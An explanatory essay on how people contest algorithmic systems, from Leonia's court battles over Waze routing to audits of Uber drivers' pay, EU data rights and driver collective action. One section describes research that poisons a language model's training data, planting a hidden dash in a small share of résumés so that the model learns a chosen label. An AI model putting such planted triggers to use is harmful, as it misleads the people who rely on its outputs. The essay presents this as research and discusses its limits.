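Leonia is a small New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, which leads into New York City. More than 140,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic congestion due to apps*. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reported that drivers had cut through Leonia for decades, but that officials blamed apps such as Waze for a sharp increase.

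On 22 January 2018 the borough of Leonia closed its side streets to through traffic from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. every day. Courthouse News counted more than 70 streets. Residents and people with a destination in Leonia could still use them, but anyone else risked a $200 fine.

The next morning the police chief, Thomas Rowe, was stuck in traffic on his way to work and checked Waze. Daily Voice's *Leonia Road Closures* reports that the app directed him to stay on the highway instead of taking a side street because the navigation companies were adding the closures to their maps. News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid* reports that the borough's attorney later said Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. If so, any effect the closures had came from the signs and the closure data in the apps' maps, not from fines.

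Local businesses complained that the closures were losing them customers, and the borough promised clearer signs. Residents of neighbouring Englewood objected to the closures, and some people raised the possibility that police stops had racist motives. The Press Group, a local newspaper publisher, reported that the mayor at the time said the closure hours might need to change as "unintended consequences" became clearer. Weehawken, another town near the Hudson River crossings, adopted a similar ordinance, according to the Associated Press (2018).

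### What the courts said

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove home through Leonia every working day, sued the borough within two weeks. The state's Department of Transportation joined the case in June. On 30 August 2018 the trial judge declared the ordinances void because Leonia had never obtained the state approval they required (*Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Bariso, 2018). State law requires the transportation commissioner to approve any local traffic rule that affects a state road, and a regulation extends this to any rule that applies within 500 feet of one. Leonia had closed streets that meet Grand Avenue, a state road.

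The judge also ordered the borough to tell Waze and other apps that the streets were open, CBS News reported. Both the closure and its reversal therefore depended on what the companies entered in their maps.

In October, the judge refused to suspend the ruling while Leonia sought approval. The judge found no tangible harm to residents, who were "simply required to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier", and held that drivers would suffer more if the closures continued. Because this was an emergency request and Leonia had not claimed any particular harm, the judge did not fully examine life on the closed streets. The borough was also concerned about slower police, fire and ambulance responses.

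Leonia had meanwhile passed new ordinances. The commissioner rejected them without examining the borough's evidence, relying on a 1955 legal opinion that towns could not create "no through" streets. The Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020). It held that the law required her to review the traffic data and reasons a town submits, but did not say what she should conclude.

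She reviewed them and refused again. The Superior Court of New Jersey upheld the refusal in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). Leonia had relied on a traffic report from 1998 and had not supplied the required certificate from its engineer. The commissioner also expected the closures to create new hazards. According to the state's traffic counts, drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge did not cause Leonia's rush-hour traffic patterns.

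That last finding contradicts the usual story about Leonia. The appeal judges did not test it themselves. They asked only whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable and supported by enough evidence. Leonia did get a hearing for its complaint, but it could not prove that apps had caused the problem, because a report from 1998 cannot show what apps did twenty years later. The best evidence would be the companies' records of how many drivers they directed along each street, but the 2022 opinion mentions no such records.

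### The machine and the world

While the case was in court, computer scientists used Leonia to develop a general proposal. In *POTs* (2018), Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues introduced Protective Optimization Technologies, tools that let affected people change a system's inputs from outside, without the operator's cooperation.

They start from software engineering theorist Michael Jackson's distinction between the machine and the world. The machine is the software and the computers that run it. The world is where people want the machine to have an effect. The two share only what the machine can sense or affect, such as the position of a driver's phone and the route on its screen. A resident waiting to back out of her driveway is part of the world, but the machine may have no record of her.

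Jackson also separates three descriptions that engineers easily confuse. For a routing app, they might read as follows:

- **Requirement:** drivers reach their destinations sooner. This describes the world as it should be once the machine is running.
- **Domain assumptions:** the streets can carry whatever traffic arrives. These describe the world before the machine is introduced.
- **Specification:** recommend the path with the shortest estimated time. This describes what the machine must do.

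A program can meet this specification and still jam a town with traffic, because the assumption is false and the requirement leaves out residents. An engineer who examines only the program will find no fault in it. An auditor who checks whether the app treats its users equally will also miss the problem, since the app might give men and women, or rich and poor drivers, equally fast routes along the same residential street.

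### An externality as a gap in social utility

Kulynych and colleagues express this omission mathematically. In their notation, *θ* is the settings an operator chooses, *U*(*θ*) is the value the operator gets, and *B*(*θ*) is the benefit to everyone affected, which the paper calls social utility. The operator doesn't know *B*, so it uses its own estimate, *B̂*.

The paper assumes an unusually well-meaning operator. It considers only settings that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting would improve *U* or *B̂* without reducing the other. From these it chooses *θ**, the setting with the highest *B̂*. An operator that knew the true benefit would follow the same procedure with *B* and arrive at *θ*°. The externality is the difference in true benefit:

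Δ*B* = *B*(*θ**) − *B*(*θ*°)

If Δ*B* is negative, the system does harm that a better-informed operator would have avoided. In an invented example, an app can direct 0, 300 or 600 cars an hour through a town. The operator's own value rises with the time its users save, and its estimate *B̂* counts only those users.

| Cars per hour through town | Hours users save (*B̂*) | Hours residents lose | True benefit (*B*) |
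|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 600 | 80 | 90 | −10 |

The operator chooses 600 cars because that is best for both its users and itself. With the true figures, it would choose 300. The externality is −10 − 20 = −30, a loss of 30 hours. Kulynych and colleagues show that, for a broad class of functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in *B̂*, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss.

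Under this definition, even the ideal setting sends 300 cars an hour through the town, because the users' gain outweighs the residents' loss. Many residents would reject that calculation, but the judge in Leonia weighed the same interests and favoured the drivers. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that no function can capture everything people need, and that adding up utilities ignores how benefits are distributed and who has power over whom.

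Even knowing the true benefit would not be enough, because a company may profit from leaving others to bear the harm. A company willing to prevent that harm could still hardly afford to learn the peculiarities of every street, and it would struggle to control what happens when several apps divert traffic at once.

*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) takes the opposite approach and makes the system account for harms it had left out. In the simplest version, the operator minimises its usual objective plus a weighted penalty for harm to outsiders, minus a weighted credit for benefits to them. A regulator can add taxes or limits at a higher level. A routing app could count every through trip on a residential street as taking two extra minutes. This would address the problem in all towns at once, but somebody has to persuade or compel the company to do it, and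 Protective Optimization Technologies are for people who can do neither.

### Changing the inputs from outside

Overdorf and colleagues report that some residents fought back against Waze by submitting false reports of road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets. This counts as resistance because it makes no demand of the operator. Uber drivers have likewise switched off their apps together to raise fares.

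Kulynych and colleagues turn such tricks into a problem with two levels. At the inner level, the system receives inputs *x*′ and chooses the settings *θ*′ that maximise its own value, *U*(*x*′; *θ*). At the outer level, the affected people choose the inputs, knowing how the system will respond. They want to

minimise the cost *C*(*x* → *x*′) of changing the inputs from *x* to *x*′, and maximise their own benefit *B*ₚₒₜ(*θ*′)

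The residents change conditions outside the app so that it no longer routes drivers through their town, without having to change its objective of finding the fastest route. They also define the benefit themselves. For Leonia, the paper sets the benefit to 1 if the app directs no through traffic into the town and to 0 otherwise.

The input in this case is the driving time on each street, which a town can increase with speed humps, stop signs, traffic lights or lower speed limits. Slowing every street would work but would also delay residents, so the aim is to change as little as possible. If *t*\* is the time a driver needs on the highway, the town looks for the street segments with the smallest total length that, when slowed, make every path through town take at least *t*\*. Mathematicians call this problem shortest-path network interdiction, and standard software can solve it.

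In an invented town, cars enter by Elm Street (1 minute, 400 metres) or Oak Street (2 minutes, 500 metres). Both lead to Mill Street (3 minutes, 900 metres), which returns to the highway. The quickest path through town takes 4 minutes, and the highway currently takes 5. If the town can raise the time on any street by up to 75 per cent, slowing Mill Street to 5.25 minutes is enough, because every path uses it. Slowing only Elm Street would leave a path of 4.75 minutes. If the limit is 25 per cent, the town must slow both Mill Street and Elm Street, which brings the quickest path to exactly 5 minutes and the total length of slowed street to 1,300 metres.

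Leonia's real network has 251 junctions and 661 road segments. Kulynych and colleagues took the map from OpenStreetMap, estimated driving times from the length and type of each road, and used Google Maps to estimate delays at junctions. The trip through town takes 4 minutes, so the app starts diverting drivers when the highway trip takes longer, which happens once highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour.

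| Largest increase allowed on a segment | Highway speed at which diversion through Leonia begins |
|---|---|
| None | about 31 mph |
| 25% | about 26 mph |
| 75% | about 19 mph |

Lieusaint, a French town that had also reported problems with Waze, has 645 junctions and 1,248 road segments. The route through town takes 7 minutes, and traffic begins to divert onto it when the highway slows to about 16 miles an hour. With increases of up to 75 per cent, the town could keep that traffic out until highway speed fell below 10 miles an hour. The method also produced a plan for a much larger network, that of Fremont, California, which has 9,215 junctions. The route through Fremont normally takes 8.5 minutes, but the plan would keep traffic on the highway for trips of up to 15.25 minutes.

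This protection makes residents' own trips longer. The paper measures the delay by calculating the quickest route between every pair of points in the town and comparing the average time before and after the changes. Plans that keep through traffic out even when the highway slows down add much more time to local trips, and the increase is greater in Lieusaint than in Leonia. People driving to the school or the shops face these delays all day, though the highway may be jammed for only a few hours.

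All of these results come from simulations. Waze's routing method is secret, so the paper assumes that the app sends drivers through the town whenever that is quicker. It also treats the highway travel time as fixed, but drivers kept out of the town would stay on the highway and slow it further, which could make the route through town quicker again. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that no change to the streets helps once highway traffic stops completely.

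### Speed humps in Leonia

Kelcie Ralph, a planning scholar at Rutgers University, had given Leonia similar advice in the first week of the closures. She recommended barriers, narrower roads and one-way streets that would make driving through town slower than waiting for the bridge, according to *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018).

After losing in court, the borough moved in that direction. In *Mayor Ziegler's Update*, the current mayor, Ziegler (2024), told residents that Leonia could not control the traffic and could only manage the symptoms. County sheriff's officers had helped keep three junctions clear on Mother's Day, when traffic is especially heavy. After a public meeting that June, an advisory committee recommended making two streets one-way, the Borough of Leonia reported.

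The borough has also installed speed humps, and the police measured speeds before and after. Speeds fell by about 5 to 6 miles an hour at five locations but by only about 1 on Wood Terrace, according to *Leonia Mayor Bill Ziegler's Status Report* (Ziegler, 2026). The borough plans more humps where the data support them. If cars on a street previously averaged 25 miles an hour, a drop of 5 miles an hour increases driving time by 25 per cent, the smallest increase in the simulation.

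The resemblance is only partial. The borough chose the locations to make streets safer, whereas the algorithm would choose a set of segments that leaves no quick path between the highway ramps. Drivers can avoid the humps unless every quick path has one. The mayor's report gives the fall in speed but not the number of through drivers who stopped coming, so it doesn't show that humps change the apps' routes.

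### Where the harm goes next

Kulynych and colleagues accept that their plan would probably shift the harm to other places, since it protects only the town that uses it and the traffic it diverts has to go elsewhere. Englewood's objections to Leonia's closures show that neighbouring towns can quickly end up in a dispute while the company that runs the app stays out of it. A plan for a whole county could count every town's residents in *B*ₚₒₜ, but the towns would have to agree on it.

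The intervention in the paper's second case study moves harm in a different way. A bank's credit model wrongly refuses loans to people with little money in their accounts. To correct this, volunteers take out carefully chosen loans and repay them, which gives the model better examples when the bank retrains it. In a simulation with a German dataset, ten such loans reduced wrongful refusals among poorer applicants by nine, or by seven when other customers also took out loans. But the bank also approved more loans that applicants would fail to repay. Kulynych and colleagues add that easier credit can harm poor borrowers, who pay more for it.

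Operators can also respond by checking a reported closure against the phones still moving along the street, then ignoring the report and the person who made it. The paper argues that such a reaction exposes the operator's power and its interest in keeping things as they are, but this exposure is useful only if a journalist, regulator or court takes notice. Real changes to a street are harder for operators to counter, because an app that ignored a speed hump would give its own users slower routes.

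Money and knowledge matter too. Leonia has its own council, police force and lawyers, and kept up its legal fight for four years. A poor district of a large city may have no power over its streets, and it may receive the traffic that richer places have pushed away. Kulynych and colleagues warn of an arms race in which the best-equipped groups deploy the most aggressive tools. They conclude that designers must build these technologies for people with less power. They have published their code, which makes it cheaper to plan the humps, but installing them still costs money.

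False signals raise a more serious objection. A false closure can send a delivery van or a volunteer firefighter on a longer route, and if false reports become common, drivers may stop believing true ones. False reports may also breach the app's terms or the law. Kulynych and colleagues respond to the charge of "gaming" by saying that they have in mind the people least able to cope with a system's effects. This is a reason to sympathise with the residents, but it doesn't help a driver who needed accurate information. The Leonia plan avoids the objection because it relies on real changes that an elected council can make openly. The council would still have to weigh the risk that speed humps delay ambulances.

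### Cities and app companies since 2024

In October 2024, travellers jammed villages in the Italian mountains when they followed Google Maps around a motorway queue. In 2026, residents of Piscataway, New Jersey, told CBS News about long lines of cars on Haywood Avenue and a neighbour who waited over 20 minutes to leave her driveway (*Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood*). Police added signs and planned rumble strips. The mayor was considering banning some left turns but feared this would move the problem to another neighbourhood. The mayor also said state officials had contacted companies such as Waze without success.

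In 2018, Leonia's police chief found Waze cooperative. One likely reason for the difference is that Leonia gave the companies a legal closure to correct on their maps. Piscataway wants them to stop recommending a street that remains open to everyone, which would mean giving their users a slower route for the sake of other people.

A 2026 experiment suggests that granting such a request need not slow drivers much overall. Google Research changed the routes of a small share of trips in ten large American cities to spread out traffic. Driving speeds rose and emissions fell across each city as a whole. This was the first large real-world test of the idea, and it shows that an operator can pursue a goal other than the fastest route for each driver. It also weakens the claim that routing apps necessarily make congestion worse.

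However, the average for a whole city can improve while one residential street gets busier. In the invented example above, moving from 600 cars to 300 would raise the total benefit, but the residents would still lose 30 hours. A city would need figures for individual streets to know whether people like those on Haywood Avenue gained. Residents would also need some influence over which streets the company considers suitable for extra traffic.

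Existing agreements mostly give cities information. Through partnerships with Google, 108 Brazilian cities receive transport data. Campo Grande used the data to set targets for 2026, including a 15 per cent cut in average travel time on its main corridors. A target like this does not count delays on side streets, so a city could meet it by moving cars there. Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* describes further tools to help transport agencies understand and manage traffic. With such data, a council in Leonia's position could argue its case far better than with a report from 1998, but the company would still choose the routes.

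Even an apparent mistake can be hard to correct. *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn* (Kast and Oldani, November 2026) describes a man near Detroit who had been unable to make the apps stop.

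## Ride-hailing platforms: drivers against pay and dismissal by algorithm

Unlike the residents of Leonia, whose streets received traffic sent by apps, ride-hailing drivers have accounts with the companies behind the software and can ask for the records held on them. They also depend on the software for a living. Uber's systems offer them trips, set passengers' fares and drivers' pay, and help decide who loses access to the app, which amounts to dismissal. Researchers call this algorithmic management.

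### How the app shapes the market

When a passenger requests a car, the matching software offers a nearby driver a fixed payment, which the driver has a few seconds to accept. If the driver declines, another driver gets the offer. The app also compares requests with free cars in each district and raises the fare where cars are scarce, which is known as surge pricing. The higher fare puts off some passengers and attracts drivers from elsewhere until the shortage ends and the fare falls. A driver who crosses the city for a surge may arrive after it has ended, when the app is already calculating the next prices from the new distribution of cars.

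Drivers can decide when and where to work, but the app largely determines what each choice pays. Uber does not publish its objectives in any detail, but its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", partly by using drivers' past behaviour (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*).

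Waiting time is the most contested part of the arrangement. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays only from the moment a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out. A driver who is logged in for ten hours, spends six of them collecting or carrying passengers, and earns £180 makes £30 an hour by Uber's definition and £18 by the tribunal's. If Uber recruits more drivers and the same person gets only five hours of trips at the same rate, the day's earnings fall to £150, which is still £30 an hour by Uber's definition but £15 by the tribunal's.

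Extra drivers shorten passengers' waits and cost Uber very little. Drivers bear the cost of their idle time, and cars circling for work expose other people on the road to congestion and exhaust fumes.

### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. The software now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

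The best recent evidence on the change comes from an audit that drivers helped to design. Binns and colleagues worked on it with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. The audit used Uber records shared by 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Average pay per logged-in hour fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance. Average pay per hour of working time, as Uber defines it, fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from unpaid waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next trip than carrying passengers.

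Uber has said that its cut remained stable when averaged over a week. The audit partly confirms this, since the mean cut was still 25 per cent. But Uber kept £11.70 per hour of a driver's trips, 38 per cent more than the £8.47 it kept in 2020 and 2021. Both can be true because the cut now varies between trips. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, the average of the two rates is 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £17 out of £50, or 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues found in the records that Uber took a larger share of higher fares, and more than half of the fare on some trips.

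When Uber calculates its cut, it subtracts passenger discounts and the charges it passes on to drivers, such as road tolls. The researchers instead used the full fare, so they may overstate what Uber received in cash, although Uber chooses to offer the discounts.

Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and neither their hours nor their experience explained the later difference in pay.

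To test whether drivers could still predict their pay, the researchers trained a statistical model to estimate a trip's pay from more than 60 features, such as distance and time of day, then tested it on trips from other years. A score of 1 means the estimates were perfect, 0 means they were no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means they were worse.

| Trips used for training | Trips predicted | Score |
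|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' years of experience may no longer help them. The collapse in 2023 supports this, but the last row does not, because a model trained on trips from 2019 predicted pay in 2024 well. Part of the collapse may come from the 2022 records, since Uber changed how it recorded fares and commission that February. Pay under the new system was also predictable given enough recent trips, but a single driver has far fewer trips than the researchers had and must judge an offer in seconds. The audit is therefore good evidence that the year was disruptive, but weaker evidence that pay has become permanently unpredictable.

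It also cannot prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers say Uber was recruiting at the time, and more competition for trips would have lengthened waits under the old prices too. Only the variation in Uber's cut can be attributed to dynamic pricing, because it could not have occurred under a fixed commission. The volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of the country's roughly 100,000 drivers.

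### The right to data and reasons

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives drivers two ways to examine or challenge these systems. Under Article 15, they can obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives drivers the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, but the driver can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

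Companies can use the word "solely" as a defence by saying that an employee took part. Uber did so in Amsterdam, where British drivers and their union took the company to court. Uber had locked several drivers out for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the messages to four of them, three of whom received no details of what they had supposedly done. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case after a fraud signal. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment. Uber had never heard the drivers' side.

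The court decided two related cases on the same day. One concerned Uber's matching, upfront pricing and driver ratings. The other concerned its competitor Ola, which assigned drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and used automated systems to allocate trips. According to WageIndicator, the court held in both cases that the information must be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. It also held that a PDF does not satisfy the drivers' right to data in a machine-readable form.

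Drivers then had to go back to court to enforce the ruling. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied with it in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. Even full compliance would have given the drivers only an explanation, and they would have needed a further claim to recover their accounts or lost earnings.

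On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company that made the assessment must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

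This standard helps a driver accused of fraud. Uber would have to identify the trips and the behaviour that counted against the driver, who could then answer that a passenger had cancelled or that the phone had lost its signal. It helps less with pay, because a driver might learn that a trip would have paid £2 more if taken an hour earlier, but not why Uber takes a larger share of expensive fares.

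Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision. High-risk systems include those that allocate work according to people's behaviour, evaluate workers or influence dismissals. The article also covers decisions that a manager makes on the basis of a system's output, because it does not contain the word "solely".

The start date of this right is unclear. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules for employment and several other fields to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* cautions that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it has applied since August 2026. However, the provision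 that defines high-risk systems was also postponed, so a platform could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets more specific rules for platforms. A platform must tell people by their first working day which automated systems it uses to monitor them or make decisions, which main parameters those systems rely on, and on what grounds it may close an account. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.

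People can also ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and the platform must give them a contact person to discuss it with. If a platform closes an account or refuses a payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

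These rules cover decisions that software only supported, so a platform cannot escape them by having an employee approve the result. Most of the rules also protect the self-employed. For people who want to be employees, the directive creates a presumption of employment where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform then has to prove that they are not employees.

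Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of it. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

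A fine of that kind goes to the EU budget. A driver in Berlin generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until Germany has a law implementing it, and must rely on the GDPR until then. The directive does not protect the British drivers in the audit, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warned that the Czech government might use a new law as an opportunity to weaken labour protection in other sectors.

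### Switching off and declining

Some drivers have tried to change the app's behaviour without waiting for courts. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) collects 30 cases in which people who work or post on platforms coordinated their use of the software. In one of the best-known cases, Uber drivers in the same area log out together. The app registers a shortage of cars and raises its prices, and the drivers log back in to collect the higher fares. Drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington did this in 2019.

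Logging off together to create a shortage is resistance rather than contestation, and passengers pay the higher fares. Drivers who stay logged in can also take the first expensive trips. The tactic probably works less well under dynamic pricing. When Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, drivers' pay rose automatically with the fare, but now the company can raise fares without raising pay by as much.

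In 2019 Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered meals for the American company DoorDash, noticed that when a driver declined an order, the company seemed to offer it again for slightly more, often 25 cents. Through the #DeclineNow campaign, they urged other drivers to decline every order below $7. By 2021 their online forum had 40,000 members, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021), which found no reliable way to measure the campaign's effect on pay.

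Sigg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the campaign. An order starts at $4, and each refusal adds 25 cents before the platform offers it again to a random free driver. Members of the campaign refuse until the pay reaches $7, while other drivers accept any offer. Reaching $7 takes twelve refusals, so a member gets the order only if all thirteen offers go to members. The probability of this is *q*¹³, where *q* is the share of free drivers who are members. Members therefore get about one order in four if *q* is 90 per cent, but only about one in 8,000 if it is 50 per cent.

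The result depends mainly on how many drivers are waiting. If there are fewer drivers than the orders require, at most one is free at any moment, and the platform has to keep making offers to that driver until the price is high enough. In the model, a driver completes two orders an hour and spends $3.60 on each. A campaign member then earns $6.80 an hour after costs, compared with 80 cents for a driver who accepts every order. If there are too many drivers, non-members take the orders that members have refused, at the higher price that resulted from the refusals. Drivers as a whole still earn more than they would without the campaign, but members can earn less than non-members.

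This explains why recruitment is so effective against drivers. A commenter in one of the campaign's groups told the researchers that the companies constantly bring in new people who accept such offers because they know no better. Sigg and colleagues propose that members work in shifts, which reduces the number waiting at any time. Shifts help large groups in their simulations, but they also spread members more thinly across the day and require them to agree on who works when.

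The campaign's own evidence is encouraging but weak. In an informal test, drivers who accepted every offer made $12.41 an hour before costs, while those who declined low offers made $21.15. The drivers were not assigned at random, so the higher earners may have worked in better areas or at better hours. The model also rests on two optimistic assumptions, that customers never cancel while an order passes from driver to driver and that the platform does not penalise refusals. Drivers in the Uber audit suspected that Uber did penalise refusals, and one described accepting a trip after refusing two because he feared the system had begun to ignore him.

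### How small a group can move a learning system

DoorDash's extra 25 cents appears to follow a fixed rule. Platforms that learn from their users' data may be easier to influence, according to Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their model a fraction *α* of the users agrees to alter its data. The company then trains its software on the mixture

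*P* = *αP*\* + (1 − *α*)*P*₀

where *P*₀ is the ordinary data and *P*\* the altered data. In the simplest strategy, members add an unusual signal to their data, such as a hidden mark in a résumé, and attach the label they want the software to learn, such as "database administrator". They succeed to the extent that the software later gives this label to anyone who carries the signal. Their success rate *S*(*α*) is at least

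1 − [(1 − *α*)/*α*] × [((1 − *ε*)*Δ* + *ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*)] × *ξ*

Here *ξ* is the largest share of the ordinary data that already carries the signal, *Δ* measures how strongly those data favour some other label, and *ε* measures how far the company's software falls short of the best possible classifier. Suppose the software is optimal (*ε* = 0), the ordinary data entirely favour another label (*Δ* = 1) and one résumé in 1,000 already contains the signal. If 1 per cent of users take part, the bound is 1 − 99 × 0.001, so they succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. If one résumé in 100 already contains the signal, the guarantee drops to 1 per cent. A small group can succeed when its members submit most of the few résumés that contain the signal.

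Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with IT skills. Members inserted a rare dash after every twentieth word and changed the skill label. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5 per cent of the training data, was consistently enough to control the model's output.

But workers often cannot change the label. When the researchers altered only the text, they had to alter about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the desired skill, or 1 to 5 per cent of the whole dataset. Even then, the model reliably included the skill in its list but did not reliably rank it first. Models trained for longer were easier to steer because they learned the planted pattern more thoroughly.

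A freelancer loses nothing by adding a hidden dash, so the experiment is a poor guide to what drivers could do. The nearest equivalent for them might be to refuse a certain kind of low-fare trip until a pricing model learns that nobody accepts it, and each refusal costs them money. An operator that discovers the dash can delete it before training. The dash also creates a false signal, like the fake road closures discussed earlier, because a client may hire a "database administrator" whom the software tagged because of a punctuation mark.

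Members also have to keep outsiders from benefiting for free. Hardt and colleagues calculate that if joining costs *c* and outsiders get a share *γ* of the benefit anyway, joining is worthwhile only once the group's success exceeds *c*/(1 − *γ*). With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders receiving half the benefit, success must be above 0.4. Someone has to bear the loss until the group is large enough to reach that level, and a union could do so.

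Later papers have relaxed some of the original assumptions. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives guarantees that a group can calculate from its own members' data if it knows how many users the platform has. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that when members follow the plan imperfectly, mistakes in the labels do the most damage. An organiser may therefore do better to train a small group well than to recruit a larger one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) studies several groups acting at once, each with only partial knowledge of the others, which is closer to how drivers organise. All three papers concern software that sorts cases into categories, and none reports a trial with drivers on a working platform.

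### The platforms' replies

Uber accused the drivers in one of the Amsterdam cases of fraud or of "activities that may otherwise harm Uber, its users, and others", according to WageIndicator. A platform should tell drivers what they are accused of, because a driver who doesn't know which trips are in dispute cannot show that they were genuine, and a false accusation does nothing for passengers' safety. The platform can still keep the exact threshold of its fraud detector secret, so that fraudsters can't stay just below it. It also needs to act quickly when a passenger reports an assault or when someone has rented out an account. The directive allows this, since a member of staff can suspend an account at once and give the reasons the same day.

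The companies have mostly lost their trade-secret claims. TaxiPoint reported that the Court of Appeal found these claims disproportionate to the effect of unexplained dismissals on drivers. The Court of Justice has since ruled that companies can still make such claims, but a judge or regulator decides each one instead of the company. The argument for secrecy is strongest for the pricing formula, which competitors could copy, and weakest for a driver's own fares and commission, which Uber used to print on the weekly statement.

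Uber's case for flexible work has fared better. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to classify all Uber drivers as employees. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) records that some drivers had supported the company and described themselves as independent entrepreneurs. Many people value fitting work around childcare or another job, which a fixed schedule would prevent. But entrepreneurs need to know the price, and under dynamic pricing drivers can't see what the customer pays or how the app calculates their share. Drivers in the audit's workshop asked for demand forecasts so they could plan their hours. Uber could publish these without assigning shifts.

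### From individual files to a pattern

One driver in that workshop had asked a passenger what she paid. It was £64, and he had received £32. One such trip proves little, because Uber can reply that its cut averages 25 per cent over the week. The link between expensive trips and larger cuts appeared only when the researchers compared many drivers' trips.

In 2021 the Amsterdam district court rejected the companies' argument that drivers were abusing their right of access by pooling data with their union, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. Drivers can therefore use their individual rights to reveal a collective pattern, but doing so takes considerable work. A typical reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 separate files, with no common number linking a fare to its payment, so the researchers matched them by time. The passenger's fare was missing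 for about a year of trips. Binns and colleagues say that the project would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's long-term efforts, and that getting answers often required complaints to regulators and legal representation.

Drivers' personal data files, even when 258 of them are pooled, do not include how many other drivers were waiting nearby, who declined the trip first and at what price, or what Uber was trying to maximise when it changed the formula. Drivers can show that their pay fell and that Uber's share of high fares rose, but without these records they cannot separate the effect of the formula from that of recruitment.

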